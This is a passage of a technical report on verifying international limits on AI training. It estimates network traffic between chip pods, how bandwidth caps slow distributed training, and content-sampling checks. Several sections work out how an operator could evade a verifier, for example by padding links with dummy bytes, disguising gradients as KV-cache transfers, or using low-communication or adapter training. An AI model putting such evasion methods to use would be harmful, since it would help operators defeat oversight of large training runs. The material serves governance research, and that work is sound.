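Coding agents, which work through a task in many short steps, can send even more. Yoon and Yu used a trace of 4,300 coding sessions from 43 developers, in which the median step had a context of 66,700 tokens, only about 1,100 of them new. If the next step runs on a different machine, the whole cache has to move (about 22 GB for Llama 3.1 70B), while the chips compute only the new tokens. Using prompt-reading times measured on four H100 chips, Yoon and Yu calculate that such a step needs a median of 28.6 GB per second from each chip. Four chips would then send about 114 GB per second, nearly as much as the estimate for a whole pod in training.

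That figure applies only while the chips are reading a prompt, and only to steps that move to a different machine. How often steps move depends on the software. Mooncake and DeepSeek send the full cache to the least busy machine at every step. If the operator instead keeps each session on one machine wherever possible, about 7.6% of steps still need a cache that the machine no longer holds, according to Yoon and Yu's model.

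In a week of production data from one application at Alibaba, Yoon and Yu found that moving the cache typically took 1.10 times as long as reading the prompt. This shows that cache transfers are a substantial load on a real service, though not how many bytes crossed a pod boundary.

### A gap of 429 in the other direction

In *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (August 2026), Prasanna reported that serving can need about 429 times as much bandwidth between sites as training does. Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator.

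The calculation starts with a 70-billion-parameter model that has read about 4,000 tokens and built a cache of 10.7 GB. To deliver the cache to another site within 40 milliseconds, a link needs

10.74 GB × 8 bits ÷ 0.04 seconds ≈ 2,147 Gb/s.

Prasanna compares this with an assumed rate of 5 Gb/s for asynchronous training, in which sites exchange gradients without waiting for each other.

The model in the example also uses an older form of attention with an unusually large cache. With grouped-query attention, which shares parts of the cache and cuts it to an eighth, the link needs 268 Gb/s, or 54 times the assumed training rate. This case is more realistic because its cache size matches Yoon and Yu's figure for Llama 3.1 70B. With DeepSeek-V3's latent attention, which has an even smaller cache, the link needs 58 Gb/s, or 12 times the training rate. Prasanna gives all three figures and warns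 that leading with the largest overstates the case.

All of these are also burst rates for a single request. At one request per second with grouped-query attention, the link would average about 11 Gb/s, roughly twice the assumed training rate.

The 429-fold figure does not contradict the 100,000-fold gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated in the other direction, because the two calculations compare different things:

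| | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Prasanna |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Between pods | Between distant sites |
| Training | 100 GB/s, gradients at every step | 0.6 GB/s, assumed asynchronous rate |
| Serving | 1 MB/s, tokens only, averaged over a busy pod | 268 GB/s, one KV cache sent in 40 milliseconds |
| Larger of the two | Training, by 100,000 times | Serving, by 429 times |

The ratios differ by a factor of about 43 million. The training figures differ by a factor of 160 and the serving figures by about 268,000, so nearly all of the gap comes from serving. A verifier therefore needs to know what the operator's serving software sends across the boundary before they can infer anything about training from the volume.

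Serving can also produce heavy traffic for long periods. Prasanna considers agent sessions of 20 steps in which 30% of the moves between sites resend the accumulated cache. Each session then sends about 25 GB, and ten new sessions per second would need about 2 Tb/s continuously. These figures again come from a model of the workload, and Prasanna plans to test such predictions on real links in late 2026.

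### Experts, media and model files

Expert parallelism can stay inside a pod only if the pod is large enough. DeepSeek's units for writing answers used 18 servers of eight chips each, or 144 chips, more than the 128 in Scher and Thiergart's pod. Splitting such a unit evenly between two pods would send activations across the uplinks at every expert layer.

To estimate this traffic roughly, suppose a model has 58 expert layers, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and 7,000 activation values per token at one byte each. Suppose also that every token needs at least one expert in the other pod at each layer. Each token then requires sending 58 × 7 KB, or about 406 KB, to the other pod and receiving the same amount back. According to nacicankaya, each of DeepSeek's servers generated about 14,800 tokens per second. Nine servers would send about 54 GB per second for their own tokens and return another 54 GB per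 second of results for the other pod's tokens. The total of 108 GB per second in each direction is again close to the rate for standard training. The whole unit would fit in a pod of 256 chips, and none of this traffic would then reach the uplink.

The bursts in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's image test would come to about 1.4 MB per image if the traffic was steady. A pod making 100 images per second would then send 140 MB per second. Standard training sends almost a thousand times more, but low-communication training would send only about a tenth as much. Video is less of a problem because the chips compute for longer between transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest adjusting the limit to the type of content and number of requests on each cluster.

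Every operator also has to load models. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, so loading them into a pod once a day averages 9.4 MB per second, not far below the 13.1 MB per second for low-communication training. If the storage is outside the pod, other files cross the uplink too. Nacicankaya uses DeepSeek's file system as a guide to storage traffic. Its traffic averages about 3 GB per second and peaks at about 40 GB per second.

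An agreement that forbids only large training runs still permits another source of heavy traffic, since smaller runs also exchange gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that companies use a significant share of their chips for experiments, a workload they did not test. In standard training, the traffic at one pod's uplink depends mainly on the size of the model and how often it updates. If the pods pass gradients around a ring, each pod in a hundred-pod run sends at most about twice as much as each pod in a two-pod run. Ten small permitted runs could therefore look much like one large forbidden run at every uplink. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to know which pods exchange data with each other.

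### Training that sends little

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which is the same work as serving a model to users. An operator could place the chips that update the model in one pod and use many other pods only to generate attempts.

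The generating pods would return text, about 20 MB for a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each at two bytes per token. The training pod would then send each generating pod the new weights, which are 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. At one update an hour, each generating pod would receive an average of 39 MB per second. Exchanging gradients every 6.2 seconds would take about 580 times as much bandwidth. The large transfers also go only into the generating pods, so each one looks like a pod loading a model. A verifier might become suspicious of a pod that loaded a new model every hour, but an operator could send updates less often or compress them.

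Adapter fine-tuning sends less data because it trains far fewer parameters. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds two thin matrices beside each large one. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67 million weights. Two thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 have 262,144 between them, which is 256 times fewer. If the same ratio held for every matrix in a 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients would take up about 550 MB instead of 140 GB.

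An exchange every 6.2 seconds would then average 88 MB per second. If each pod also trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, the average would fall to about 180 KB per second. Even without compression, that is only about twice Scher and Thiergart's estimate for token traffic. An operator could also use adapters for reinforcement learning, sending 550 MB of new weights instead of 140 GB. These figures are calculated from the number of parameters and are not evidence that the combined methods would train a model well.

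Reinforcement learning and adapters normally start from a finished model, which limits what training an operator can hide by using them. An agreement meant to stop the training of new large models from scratch would still cover the earlier stage, which is usually easier to detect. But if the operator already has a strong model, further training may be the main concern. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name both methods as weak points of a traffic limit. They leave open whether reinforcement learning under such a limit could make a model much more capable, and whether adapters could replace ordinary training from the start.

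A run that stays inside one pod doesn't need any of these methods, but saving copies of the model outside the pod could still make it noticeable. Saving the 4.9 TB training state of Llama 3.1 405B once a day would average 56 MB per second. The operator could avoid this by putting the storage inside the pod. Nacicankaya expects the blind spot to grow as manufacturers connect more chips with copper cables, from 72 per group in current Nvidia systems to 576 in planned ones.

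### Padding permitted work upward

From the first day of monitoring, an operator could pad the traffic between pods with dummy bytes to a constant total, which would raise the traffic the verifier expects from permitted work. When the operator began to train a model, it would replace some of the dummy bytes with gradients. The total would stay the same, and the verifier could not see the change on encrypted links.

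This would be much less of a burden than the web figures suggest. Raising serving traffic from 85 KB per second to the 13.1 MB per second of low-communication training takes about 150 dummy bytes for every real one. A web user would find that intolerable, but the padded traffic would use less than 0.03% of a single 400 Gb/s link, which the operator of a large cluster already has. Yoon and Yu describe clusters in which every chip has its own 400 Gb/s link to the network. If all those links could run at full speed, a pod of 128 chips could send 6.4 TB per second, and the 131 GB per second of standard training would take up 2% of that.

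The operator's main difficulty would be explaining the traffic. Serving a model doesn't require sending meaningless bytes between pods, so the verifier could forbid them. KV caches are a better disguise because they have a legitimate purpose. An operator who moves the full cache at every step of a coding session sends about 13 times as many full caches as one who moves it only in the 7.6% of steps where the machine no longer holds it. Both are ordinary ways to run a service, so the verifier could not easily show that an operator had chosen the first to hide something.

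A verifier could check the claim against other measurements. At 328 KB per token, a pod that sends 120 GB per second of cache data for Llama 3.1 70B must be handling about 366,000 tokens of context every second. If the building receives too few requests to account for that, the operator would have to explain the mismatch. It could have a legitimate cause, since coding agents resend the same context many times and a company's own agents may run entirely inside the building. According to *ARK*, serving software can determine the size, destination and start time of each transfer as soon as it finishes reading the prompt. An operator could therefore report every transfer, but the verifier would still need to confirm that the bytes were cache data.

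### Refusing high-volume serving

The reply to the overlap argument is that a verifier doesn't have to accept every serving design. The agreement could require each pod to serve requests on its own and limit the uplink to tokens. Training that exchanges gradients between pods would then stand out again, unless the exchanges were small enough to fit within the token allowance.

Operators would probably lose little by refusing KV transfers between distant sites. In the *Prefill-as-a-Service* case study, a separate site with faster chips read the long prompts for a model with about a trillion parameters. This raised the number of requests served by 54% compared with a single cluster of identical chips, and cut the wait for the first token by 64% for the slowest tenth of requests. But the faster chips cost more, and at equal cost the gain was only about 15%. Giving up the arrangement would therefore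 reduce throughput by about 13% for the same money. The comparison cluster also separated reading prompts from writing output, so the 15% is only the benefit of doing the two at different sites.

Within a building, the operator could keep both groups of chips in the same pod. *ARK* describes a reference deployment of DeepSeek-V3 that separates reading from writing on 96 H100 chips, which would fit in a pod of 128, but DeepSeek's own arrangement of 22 servers, or 176 chips, would not. The main drawback would be reduced flexibility. *Prefill-as-a-Service* notes that the mix of long and short requests changes constantly, so a fixed division leaves some chips idle while others fall behind. An operator with identical chips can move them between the two jobs, but only within each pod if the caches can't leave it.

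Coding agents would be harder to accommodate. If a session moved to another pod without its cache, the new pod would have to process about 66,700 tokens again instead of 1,100 new ones, about 60 times as much work. Keeping each session in one pod avoids most of this, and the pod could also store older caches on its own drives. Prasanna calculates that, at ordinary chip prices, recomputing a cache is cheaper than sending it between sites. Sending it becomes worthwhile when scarce chips and repeated use of the same cache make the computation 5 to 20 times more valuable, and both conditions are common for agents.

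Model loading needs an exception under any serving design. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest counting bytes over longer periods, allowing rare bursts, or sending every model through a server that the verifier trusts. That server would check that the agreement permits the model before passing it to the pod. This check would also obstruct the reinforcement learning arrangement described above, because every new set of weights would need approval before reaching the generating pods.

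A verifier can instead accommodate serving by enlarging the pods. A 256-chip pod can contain DeepSeek's whole serving unit, so less legitimate traffic needs to cross the uplink, but it can also contain twice as much training. Refusing high-volume designs makes the traffic between pods easier to interpret but does not address a training run inside a single pod.

### Checking what the traffic contains

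Other proposals avoid the overlap by examining the data instead of counting it. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the Prover (the operator) declares what models, data and code it ran, and the Verifier checks whether the traffic matches. This takes several steps:

1. The two parties install network taps on every chip's connections, or at a higher level such as one tap per server.
2. The taps record random samples of the data that enters and leaves, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to compute.
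3. The Verifier re-runs a random sample of the kernels on chips that both parties have secured, to check that their instructions do what the operator claims.
4. The Verifier compares the kernels and other recorded data with the declared code, to check that the cluster ran that code and nothing else.

Sampling is necessary because a tap on a link carrying 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Baker and colleagues call the fourth step "an unsolved problem". The Verifier could work out which kernels and data the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the recorded samples, but no existing version of either method works against a determined operator.

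Another proposal is for the Verifier to re-run parts of the declared work. For serving, the Verifier would check, for a random sample of prompts, that the declared model gives the recorded answers. For training, the operator would save copies of the model along the way, and the Verifier would repeat the training between two consecutive copies to see whether the result roughly matches. The Verifier could also require random starting weights and a random order for the training data, which would make it harder for an operator to invent a record that passes this test without doing the work. A random order fixed in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains, so this type of training is difficult to check by content as well as by volume.

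Nacicankaya describes how sampling might work inside a building. The connections between one 256-chip unit and the rest of the cluster can carry about 205 Tb/s. Optical splitters would copy the light from every link, and a switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s, would cost an estimated $25,000 per unit, which is 0.2% of the unit's price. The operator would label each transfer with its job, type and layer, and the Verifier would recompute some of the samples from the declared work. A piece of a gradient or KV cache contains so many numbers that it is effectively unique, so gradients labeled as a cache would fail the comparison. The design depends on optical links, and copper connections inside a pod would be much harder to sample.

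A simple calculation shows why content can help where volume fails. If a share q of the traffic is false and the Verifier checks k random samples, the chance of finding at least one false sample is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

An operator might hide 13.1 MB per second of gradients among 5.2 GB per second of real cache data, roughly what a pod would send while reading prompts for Ring-2.5-1T. The gradients would be about 0.25% of the total, far too little to notice by volume, but 1,200 samples would give a 95% chance of catching them. With 120 GB per second of cache data, the Verifier would need about 27,500 samples. Padding therefore still helps the operator, but the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the traffic. This assumes that the samples are random and that the Verifier can reliably recognize a false one, which Baker and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

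*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check at the building's outside connection, where the traffic is light enough to cover all of it. A "Secure Gateway Device" would hash all data entering and leaving and send only the hashes to the Verifier, while the operator kept the data. The Verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the computation and check the result without revealing the data to the Verifier. Using the same formula as above, the paper calculates that 3,200 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% of the records were false.

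The device works only at the outside connection, so it would not directly detect training inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues want to stop the operator from getting the results of undeclared work out. For example, if the operator used a secretly trained model to answer customers, those answers should not match the ones the facility got by re-running the prompts on the declared model. This could catch a run that never left its pod, but only once the operator tried to use the model through the monitored connection. Cankaya and colleagues have only designed the device, and they leave the re-running to other researchers. The device also depends on physical monitoring to ensure that the building has no other way to communicate with the outside.

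## How much training a byte limit rules out

A verifier who restricts serving to requests and answers can cap each pod's uplink at a rate that honest operators rarely notice. An operator who trains across several pods then has to send the model's updates through the capped uplinks. A state would probably accept the delay if the cap only doubled the length of a training run, but if the cap made the run a hundred times longer, the operator would have to settle for a much smaller run.

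### Exchange time and computing time

In the simplest case, each pod holds a complete copy of the model. The pods train separately for a while and then exchange their updates. The delay depends on seven quantities:

- **N** is the number of parameters in the model.
- **A** is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which equals N in a dense model.
- **b** is the number of bytes a pod sends per parameter.
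- **β** is the cap, in bytes per second in each direction.
- **H** is the number of training steps between exchanges.
- **B** is the number of tokens each pod processes per step.
- **R** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the pod performs per second.

An exchange takes N·b/β seconds. Training needs about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients, so H steps take H·B·6A/R seconds. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

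slowdown = (N·b / β) ÷ (H·B·6A / R).

If the pods keep training while updates are in transit, a ratio of 96 makes the run take 96 times as long, and a ratio below 1 causes no delay. If the pods stop and wait, the run takes (1 + the ratio) times as long. These estimates come from simple arithmetic, not a published result, and ignore any loss of quality from exchanging updates less often.

Lucid Computing's August 2026 design caps a pod of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 125 MB per second (1 Gb/s). The pod performs 2.88 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second in training. Suppose it trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step and sends one byte per parameter in each exchange. A step takes about 8.3 seconds, and an exchange takes 100 GB ÷ 125 MB per second = 800 seconds. Exchanging after every step makes the run about 96 times slower. If the pod exchanges after every 100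 steps instead, the 800-second transfer fits within the 833 seconds of computing between exchanges, so the cap causes no delay.

The table gives the ratio for the same pod under three caps. The last column uses the compression from the SparseLoCo optimizer, which sends about 0.027 bytes per parameter, and counts uploads only:

| Cap per pod | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, compressed |
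|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 96 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | 12,000 | 120 | 3.3 |
| 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 96,000 | 960 | 26 |

The loosest cap stops ordinary training but has no effect on low-communication training. The tightest cap, which Scher and Thiergart suggested, still causes a serious delay even with heavy compression. Their example gives a larger slowdown of about 105. Each pod in it processes only about 131,000 tokens per step instead of 4 million, so it does much less computing between exchanges.

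### Pod memory limits the size of the model

For a dense model, N and A are equal and cancel out. A model ten times as large has ten times as many values to exchange, but each token also takes ten times as much arithmetic, so the slowdown stays the same. The cap therefore doesn't limit the model's size, but the pod's memory does, because each pod has to hold the full training state.

The chips in Lucid Computing's pod have 13.5 TB of fast memory. Lucid assumes 8 bytes of training state per parameter for an operator who uses low-precision numbers aggressively, and about 16 for more conventional training. The pod could train a model of up to about 1.7 trillion parameters in the first case and 840 billion in the second. Using the servers' ordinary memory as well would raise the total to 30.5 TB and the limits to 3.8 trillion and 1.9 trillion. The real limits are somewhat lower, since activations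 and DiLoCo's extra values also take up memory.

Even a model with 1.7 trillion parameters is about four times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If this larger model is dense, training it on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A hundred pods could perform them in about five months if the exchanges caused no delay and no quality were lost.

A cap slows the training of mixture-of-experts models more than that of dense models. A pod has to exchange all N parameters but does arithmetic with only A of them for each token, so the slowdown grows by a factor of N/A. Lucid sizes its pod to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active, so the factor is 15. A smaller model with the same proportions would train about 1,440 times slower with an exchange at every step, and 14 times slower with one every 100 steps. The operator could train a dense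 model instead, but would lose the computational savings of a mixture-of-experts model.

The way pods exchange updates can add another factor of up to 2. The formula assumes that each pod sends its update to a central server and receives the average back. Pods that pass their updates around a ring each carry up to twice as much traffic. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that pods without a central server cannot do better than a ring.

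These factors multiply to 96 × 15 × 2 = 2,880, which accounts for Lucid's estimate that exchanging gradients at every step would slow a very large mixture-of-experts model by a factor of about 2,900.

### How long pods can train alone

H and B affect the slowdown only through their product, the number of tokens a pod processes between exchanges. At the 1 Gb/s cap and one byte per parameter, a pod training a dense model has to process about 384 million tokens for the computation to take as long as an exchange.

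Published runs exchange updates much sooner than that. The sites that trained Covenant-72B each processed about 12 million tokens per round. But the run's compression lowers the requirement to about 10.5 million tokens, so the uploads would just fit under the cap. If each pod had to fetch the updates of 19 others, as Covenant's sites did, the downloads would take about 17 times as long as the computing and would not fit. A server outside the pods could merge the updates first, but the merged update would contain more nonzero values and compress less well.

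The operator could lengthen the rounds by raising H. The evidence on how far H can be raised comes from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model in which training with 125 steps between exchanges did slightly worse than ordinary training, and training with 500 steps did worse still.

Raising B, the batch in each pod, brings diminishing returns, as adding sites did in the first DiLoCo experiments. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the improvement from one step:

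improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + b₀/b),

where b is the batch size in tokens and b₀ is the "noise scale". A batch of size b₀ gives half the maximum improvement and one of 4b₀ gives 80%, so four times as much text makes the step only 1.6 times as useful. The noise scale grows as a model improves, but researchers disagree about how quickly the best batch size grows with the size of the run.

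The batch size matters more as the operator adds pods. With 4 million tokens per pod, 100 pods would process 400 million tokens per step, compared with 16 million in Llama 3.1's training. If the operator kept the total at 16 million, each pod would get 160,000 tokens per step. The pods would then need 2,400 steps between exchanges to avoid a delay at one byte per parameter, or about 66 with SparseLoCo's compression, again counting uploads only. To avoid the cap without giving up scale, the operator therefore needs heavy compression, unusually long intervals or very large batches, and nobody has tested these on a model near the pod's memory limit.

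Experiments under a real cap could replace some of this arithmetic. *SPICE* (2026) describes a suitable set-up, in which eight copies of a model train, each behind its own limits on total incoming and outgoing traffic. The limits cover all of a copy's connections, and the researchers disable the chips' other communication routes. Their models have only 134 million and 551 million parameters, so much larger models would still need a similar test.

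### A cap based on serving

Lucid Computing sets its cap by estimating the most traffic a pod could need for serving. At half its peak speed, the pod can read about 450,000 tokens per second and write about 100,000. Lucid allows four bytes per token of text and multiplies the incoming total by three for message formats, encryption and retries:

| Traffic | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|
| Incoming text | 5 to 6 MB/s |
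| Incoming requests with many images | 30 to 60 MB/s |
| Outgoing text | 1 to 2 MB/s |
| Outgoing lists of numbers that represent text (embeddings) | 10 MB/s |
| Cap in each direction, averaged over a minute | 125 MB/s |

The cap is a thousand times higher than Scher and Thiergart's, mostly to leave room for images and a safety margin. A cap of 11 MB per second would still be twice what incoming text needs. Under that cap, with an exchange every 100 steps, the dense model in the example would train about 11 times slower, while the higher cap would not slow it.

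A verifier could also set a tighter limit on outgoing traffic, since serving sends out less data than it takes in. With an outgoing limit of 20 MB per second, twice Lucid's highest estimate, uploads alone would make the same run about six times slower. Faster chips would not change these ratios if the verifier raised the cap in proportion to the number of tokens served, because R and β would rise together.

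Lucid also requires each pod to be a "pure inference appliance". Web searches, code execution and other tools would run outside the pod and return their results as new requests. A router would assign each of those requests to a random pod, and pods could not contact each other directly. A long conversation would therefore move to a different pod at almost every turn, and the new pod would have to read the whole context again. Lucid includes this extra reading in its traffic estimate but says the effect on serving performance needs more research. The effect would probably be largest for coding agents.

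### Models that no pod can hold

Lucid's main estimate is for a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size its pods can serve. The training state would take 480 TB even at 8 bytes per parameter. Low-communication training between pods would not work in its usual form, because no pod could hold a complete copy of the training state. The operator would have to divide the layers among at least 16 pods, or 36 without using the servers' ordinary memory, and send activations from one group of layers to the next.

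Random routing is meant to disrupt training that splits a model's layers across pods. If a pod finishes its layers and sends the activations back through the router, they may arrive at a pod that holds the wrong layers. Lucid's "delivery bound" estimates how much capacity these misses use. If only a fraction f of the pods can use s bytes, delivering them takes at least s/f bytes of incoming capacity on average. When one pod in 16 holds the right layers, the operator needs about 16 attempts, and each miss uses up part of another pod's capped connection.

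Storing more copies of each group of layers doesn't help, because total memory is fixed. If each pod has memory m and the training state takes up Σ, on average a fraction m/Σ of the pods can hold a given group. For this model, that is 30.5 ÷ 480, or about 1 in 16. Splitting the layers into smaller groups lets a pod hold more groups but leaves the fraction unchanged.

The calculation then runs as follows:

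1. Without a cap, the training would process about 12,000 tokens per second for each pod.
2. Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between 16 pods twice, once as activations and once as gradients, which makes 30 crossings.
3. Each crossing carries about 32 KB, or 8 KB if the operator compresses it by a factor of four. That comes to about 246 KB per token.
4. Random routing multiplies this by about 16, to roughly 3.9 MB.
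5. At 125 MB per second, each pod can support only about 32 tokens per second.

The run would therefore be about 370 times slower, which Lucid Computing rounds down to a minimum slowdown of about 350 times. This estimate is generous to the operator because it assumes perfect overlap of computing and communication, no hardware failures and no overhead for combining several copies of the model. Lucid's central estimates are slowdowns of about 1,000 to 10,000 times.

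A factor of 370 would raise the compute needed for a 40-trillion-token training run from about 69 million chip-hours to 26 billion. A fleet of 10,000 pods, or 720,000 chips, would take about four years to finish the run. Few operators could hide a fleet that large for that long, so the design would probably prevent training at this scale if its assumptions held.

### Weak points in the 350-fold estimate

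Lucid Computing considers the assignment of pods to routers the most important weakness. If the operator could put all the pods that hold the same layers behind one router, every random choice would reach a suitable pod. The slowdown would fall to a factor of between 90 and 220 without compression, and about 25 with it. With compression, the fleet of 10,000 pods could finish the run in a little over three months. Lucid proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and regularly reassign them. Moving each pod's share of the model to match the new assignments would take the operator 30 to 70 hours under the cap.

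Undeclared storage inside the pods would also help the operator, because each pod could hold more of the model. Lucid therefore proposes that inspectors check and limit it.

Better compression may be a more serious threat. Lucid assumes that an operator can compress activations by a factor of four, and lowers its estimate of the slowdown to about 140 if a factor of eight and an unusually narrow model both work. *ResBM* (2026) reports a model design that compresses activations by a factor of 128 without slowing the model's learning. With that much compression, the same calculation gives a slowdown of only about 12, or none at all if the operator also defeated the random routing.

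Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients. The ResBM paper cites evidence that the errors build up from layer to layer and do more damage in deeper models. However, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralized training with pipelines "now well established" and notes that a public run has used another compression method for activations and their gradients. Nobody has shown that either method works near 60 trillion parameters, but a factor of four no longer looks like a safe upper limit.

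The estimated slowdown is also smaller for models only slightly too large for a pod. A model of 12 trillion parameters with the same proportion of active parameters and the same layer width would need four pods instead of 16. With fourfold compression, Lucid's formula gives a slowdown of about 74-fold, much less than 350-fold. That would still deter many operators, but a state that wanted a modest lead might accept a smaller target.

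The estimate's source is another reason for caution. Lucid sells verification technology, and MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a description of the company for research fellows, says the company works on computing clusters that produce cryptographic evidence of how and where AI jobs ran. An AI system, which Lucid calls "Claude/Fable Deep Research", generated the analysis. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but some of the evidence is out of date. For example, the analysis says the largest public DiLoCo-style runs trained models with about 10 billion parameters, although Covenant-72B had already reached 72 billion.

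Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it. The company is working on a prototype, and its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test which combinations of verification methods survive attack.

### Updates that every pod needs

Random routing does much less to stop low-communication training of a model that fits in one pod. Each pod holds a copy of the model, so every pod needs the same averaged update. In the delivery bound, f therefore equals 1 and the penalty disappears.

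The operator would need a server outside the pods. Lucid's router randomizes where requests go, but a pod's answer returns to whoever sent the request, so the server could collect each pod's changes from its answers. It could then average the changes and send the result back as a stream of requests.

If the server simply cut the average into pieces, some pods would receive duplicates and miss other pieces. With erasure coding, a standard way to protect data against loss, a pod can rebuild the whole file from any large enough set of coded pieces. For an update of 1.7 TB, each pod would need about 1.7 million pieces of 1 MB. Random routing would typically make the number a pod received vary by about 1,300, or less than 0.1%, so the operator would need to send very little extra.

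Lucid Computing says its estimates do not cover training a model that fits in one pod, but it also claims the router and cap "deny such runs any efficient multi-pod scale-out". The slowdown formula does not support that claim in general. At 1 Gb/s, the cap would not delay a dense model with an exchange every 400 million tokens, and random routing would add almost no delay. The operator would still have to accept some loss of quality, and a mixture-of-experts model would need longer intervals or more compression. Lucid's design therefore limits the size of a secretly trained model much more effectively than it limits the number of pods that can help train it.

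### Limits without a cap

Moving data also limits training in clusters with no byte limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on Nvidia's H100 chips and estimated that above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Above about 2 × 10³¹ operations, even a cluster with unlimited chips could not finish in three months, because some steps have to happen in sequence and each takes at least a few millionths of a second.

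These limits are too high to help a verifier. Scher and Thiergart are interested in much smaller runs, and even a limit of 10²⁶ operations would be 200 times below the point where data movement starts to matter. The estimates also assume fast connections between servers. In the simplified version of the calculation, the largest run that keeps the chips busy is proportional to the fourth power of network speed, which helps explain why a cap is so damaging to ordinary training.

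The simulation does not include training that exchanges updates only every hundred steps, so it provides little evidence about whether DiLoCo would work under a cap.

### A simulation that includes lost quality

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much an operator would lose by training over slow links. The hypothetical operator splits a run among small groups of chips, called nodes, to avoid having to register them. Each node has no more computing power than 16 H100 chips and connects to the others at 100 Mb/s. The operator has up to two years to train.

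The simulation starts with the total computation and reduces it in two stages:

useful computation = total computation × η × χ.

The factor η covers losses from spreading the run over many nodes. It combines penalties for infrequent exchanges, compressed updates, averaging many copies of the model and, if the operator splits a copy between nodes, compressed activations. The factor χ covers the waste from training a model that is too small for the amount of computation, which happens when a node's memory can't hold a larger one.

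Exchanging updates infrequently wastes only about 2% to 10% of the computation. For a model of 250 billion parameters, synchronizing every 50 steps leaves η at about 0.91 before the other penalties. Compressing the updates 150-fold wastes another 1%. Averaging many copies usually wastes the most, and can waste up to 85%.

The table shows the cheapest set-up for four targets. The targets count computation after the losses in η but before those in χ:

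| Target (operations) | Nodes | Parameters | Share of total that is useful | Useful computation | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91 billion | 78% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 160 billion | 23% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 250 billion | 5% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 180 billion | 8% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

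Increasing total computation from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies the cost by about 124 but the useful computation by only about 3.3. The operator can nominally exceed a legal threshold without getting a model as good as that much computation would normally produce. In this simulation, the operator has to give up scale, mainly because the run needs many small nodes.

Memory matters here for the same reason as in Lucid's pods. The cheapest set-ups often use chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. A node of 50 older A100 chips computes about as fast as one of 16 H100s but has three times the memory. Rahman therefore recommends requiring any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory to be registered, even if its chips are slow. He estimates this would reduce the largest model an unregistered node could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and raise the cost of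 reaching 10²⁵ operations by about half.

He also varied the speed of the connections while keeping the target at 10²⁵ operations:

| Speed per node | Nodes | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Slowing the links from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s multiplies the cost by only 2.4, but slowing them from 100 to 10 Mb/s multiplies it by 91. The factor of 91 somewhat overstates the effect, because the operator at 10 Mb/s gets a larger and better-proportioned model.

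These network speeds are easier to compare after adjusting for the chips that share them. Lucid Computing's pod has about 23 times the peak computing speed of one of Rahman's 16-chip nodes, so its 1 Gb/s cap works out to about 44 Mb/s per node. Rahman estimates a cost of $34 million at average Chinese internet speeds, with uploads at 47 Mb/s, which is less than three times the cost at 1 Gb/s. That extra cost would not stop a state. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s for 128 chips works out to 0.125 Mb/s for 16 H100s, an eightieth of the slowest speed Rahman tested. His results therefore suggest that Lucid's cap is too loose to stop low-communication training of models that fit in a pod, but they do not show that a much tighter cap would fail.

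Rahman recommends against bandwidth caps, but his main objection does not apply to pods in a declared data center. The operator in his scenario hides small nodes among ordinary internet customers, and he considers it impossible to restrict everyone's connection enough to stop this. Inspectors who already have access to a data center could limit its links without affecting anyone else.

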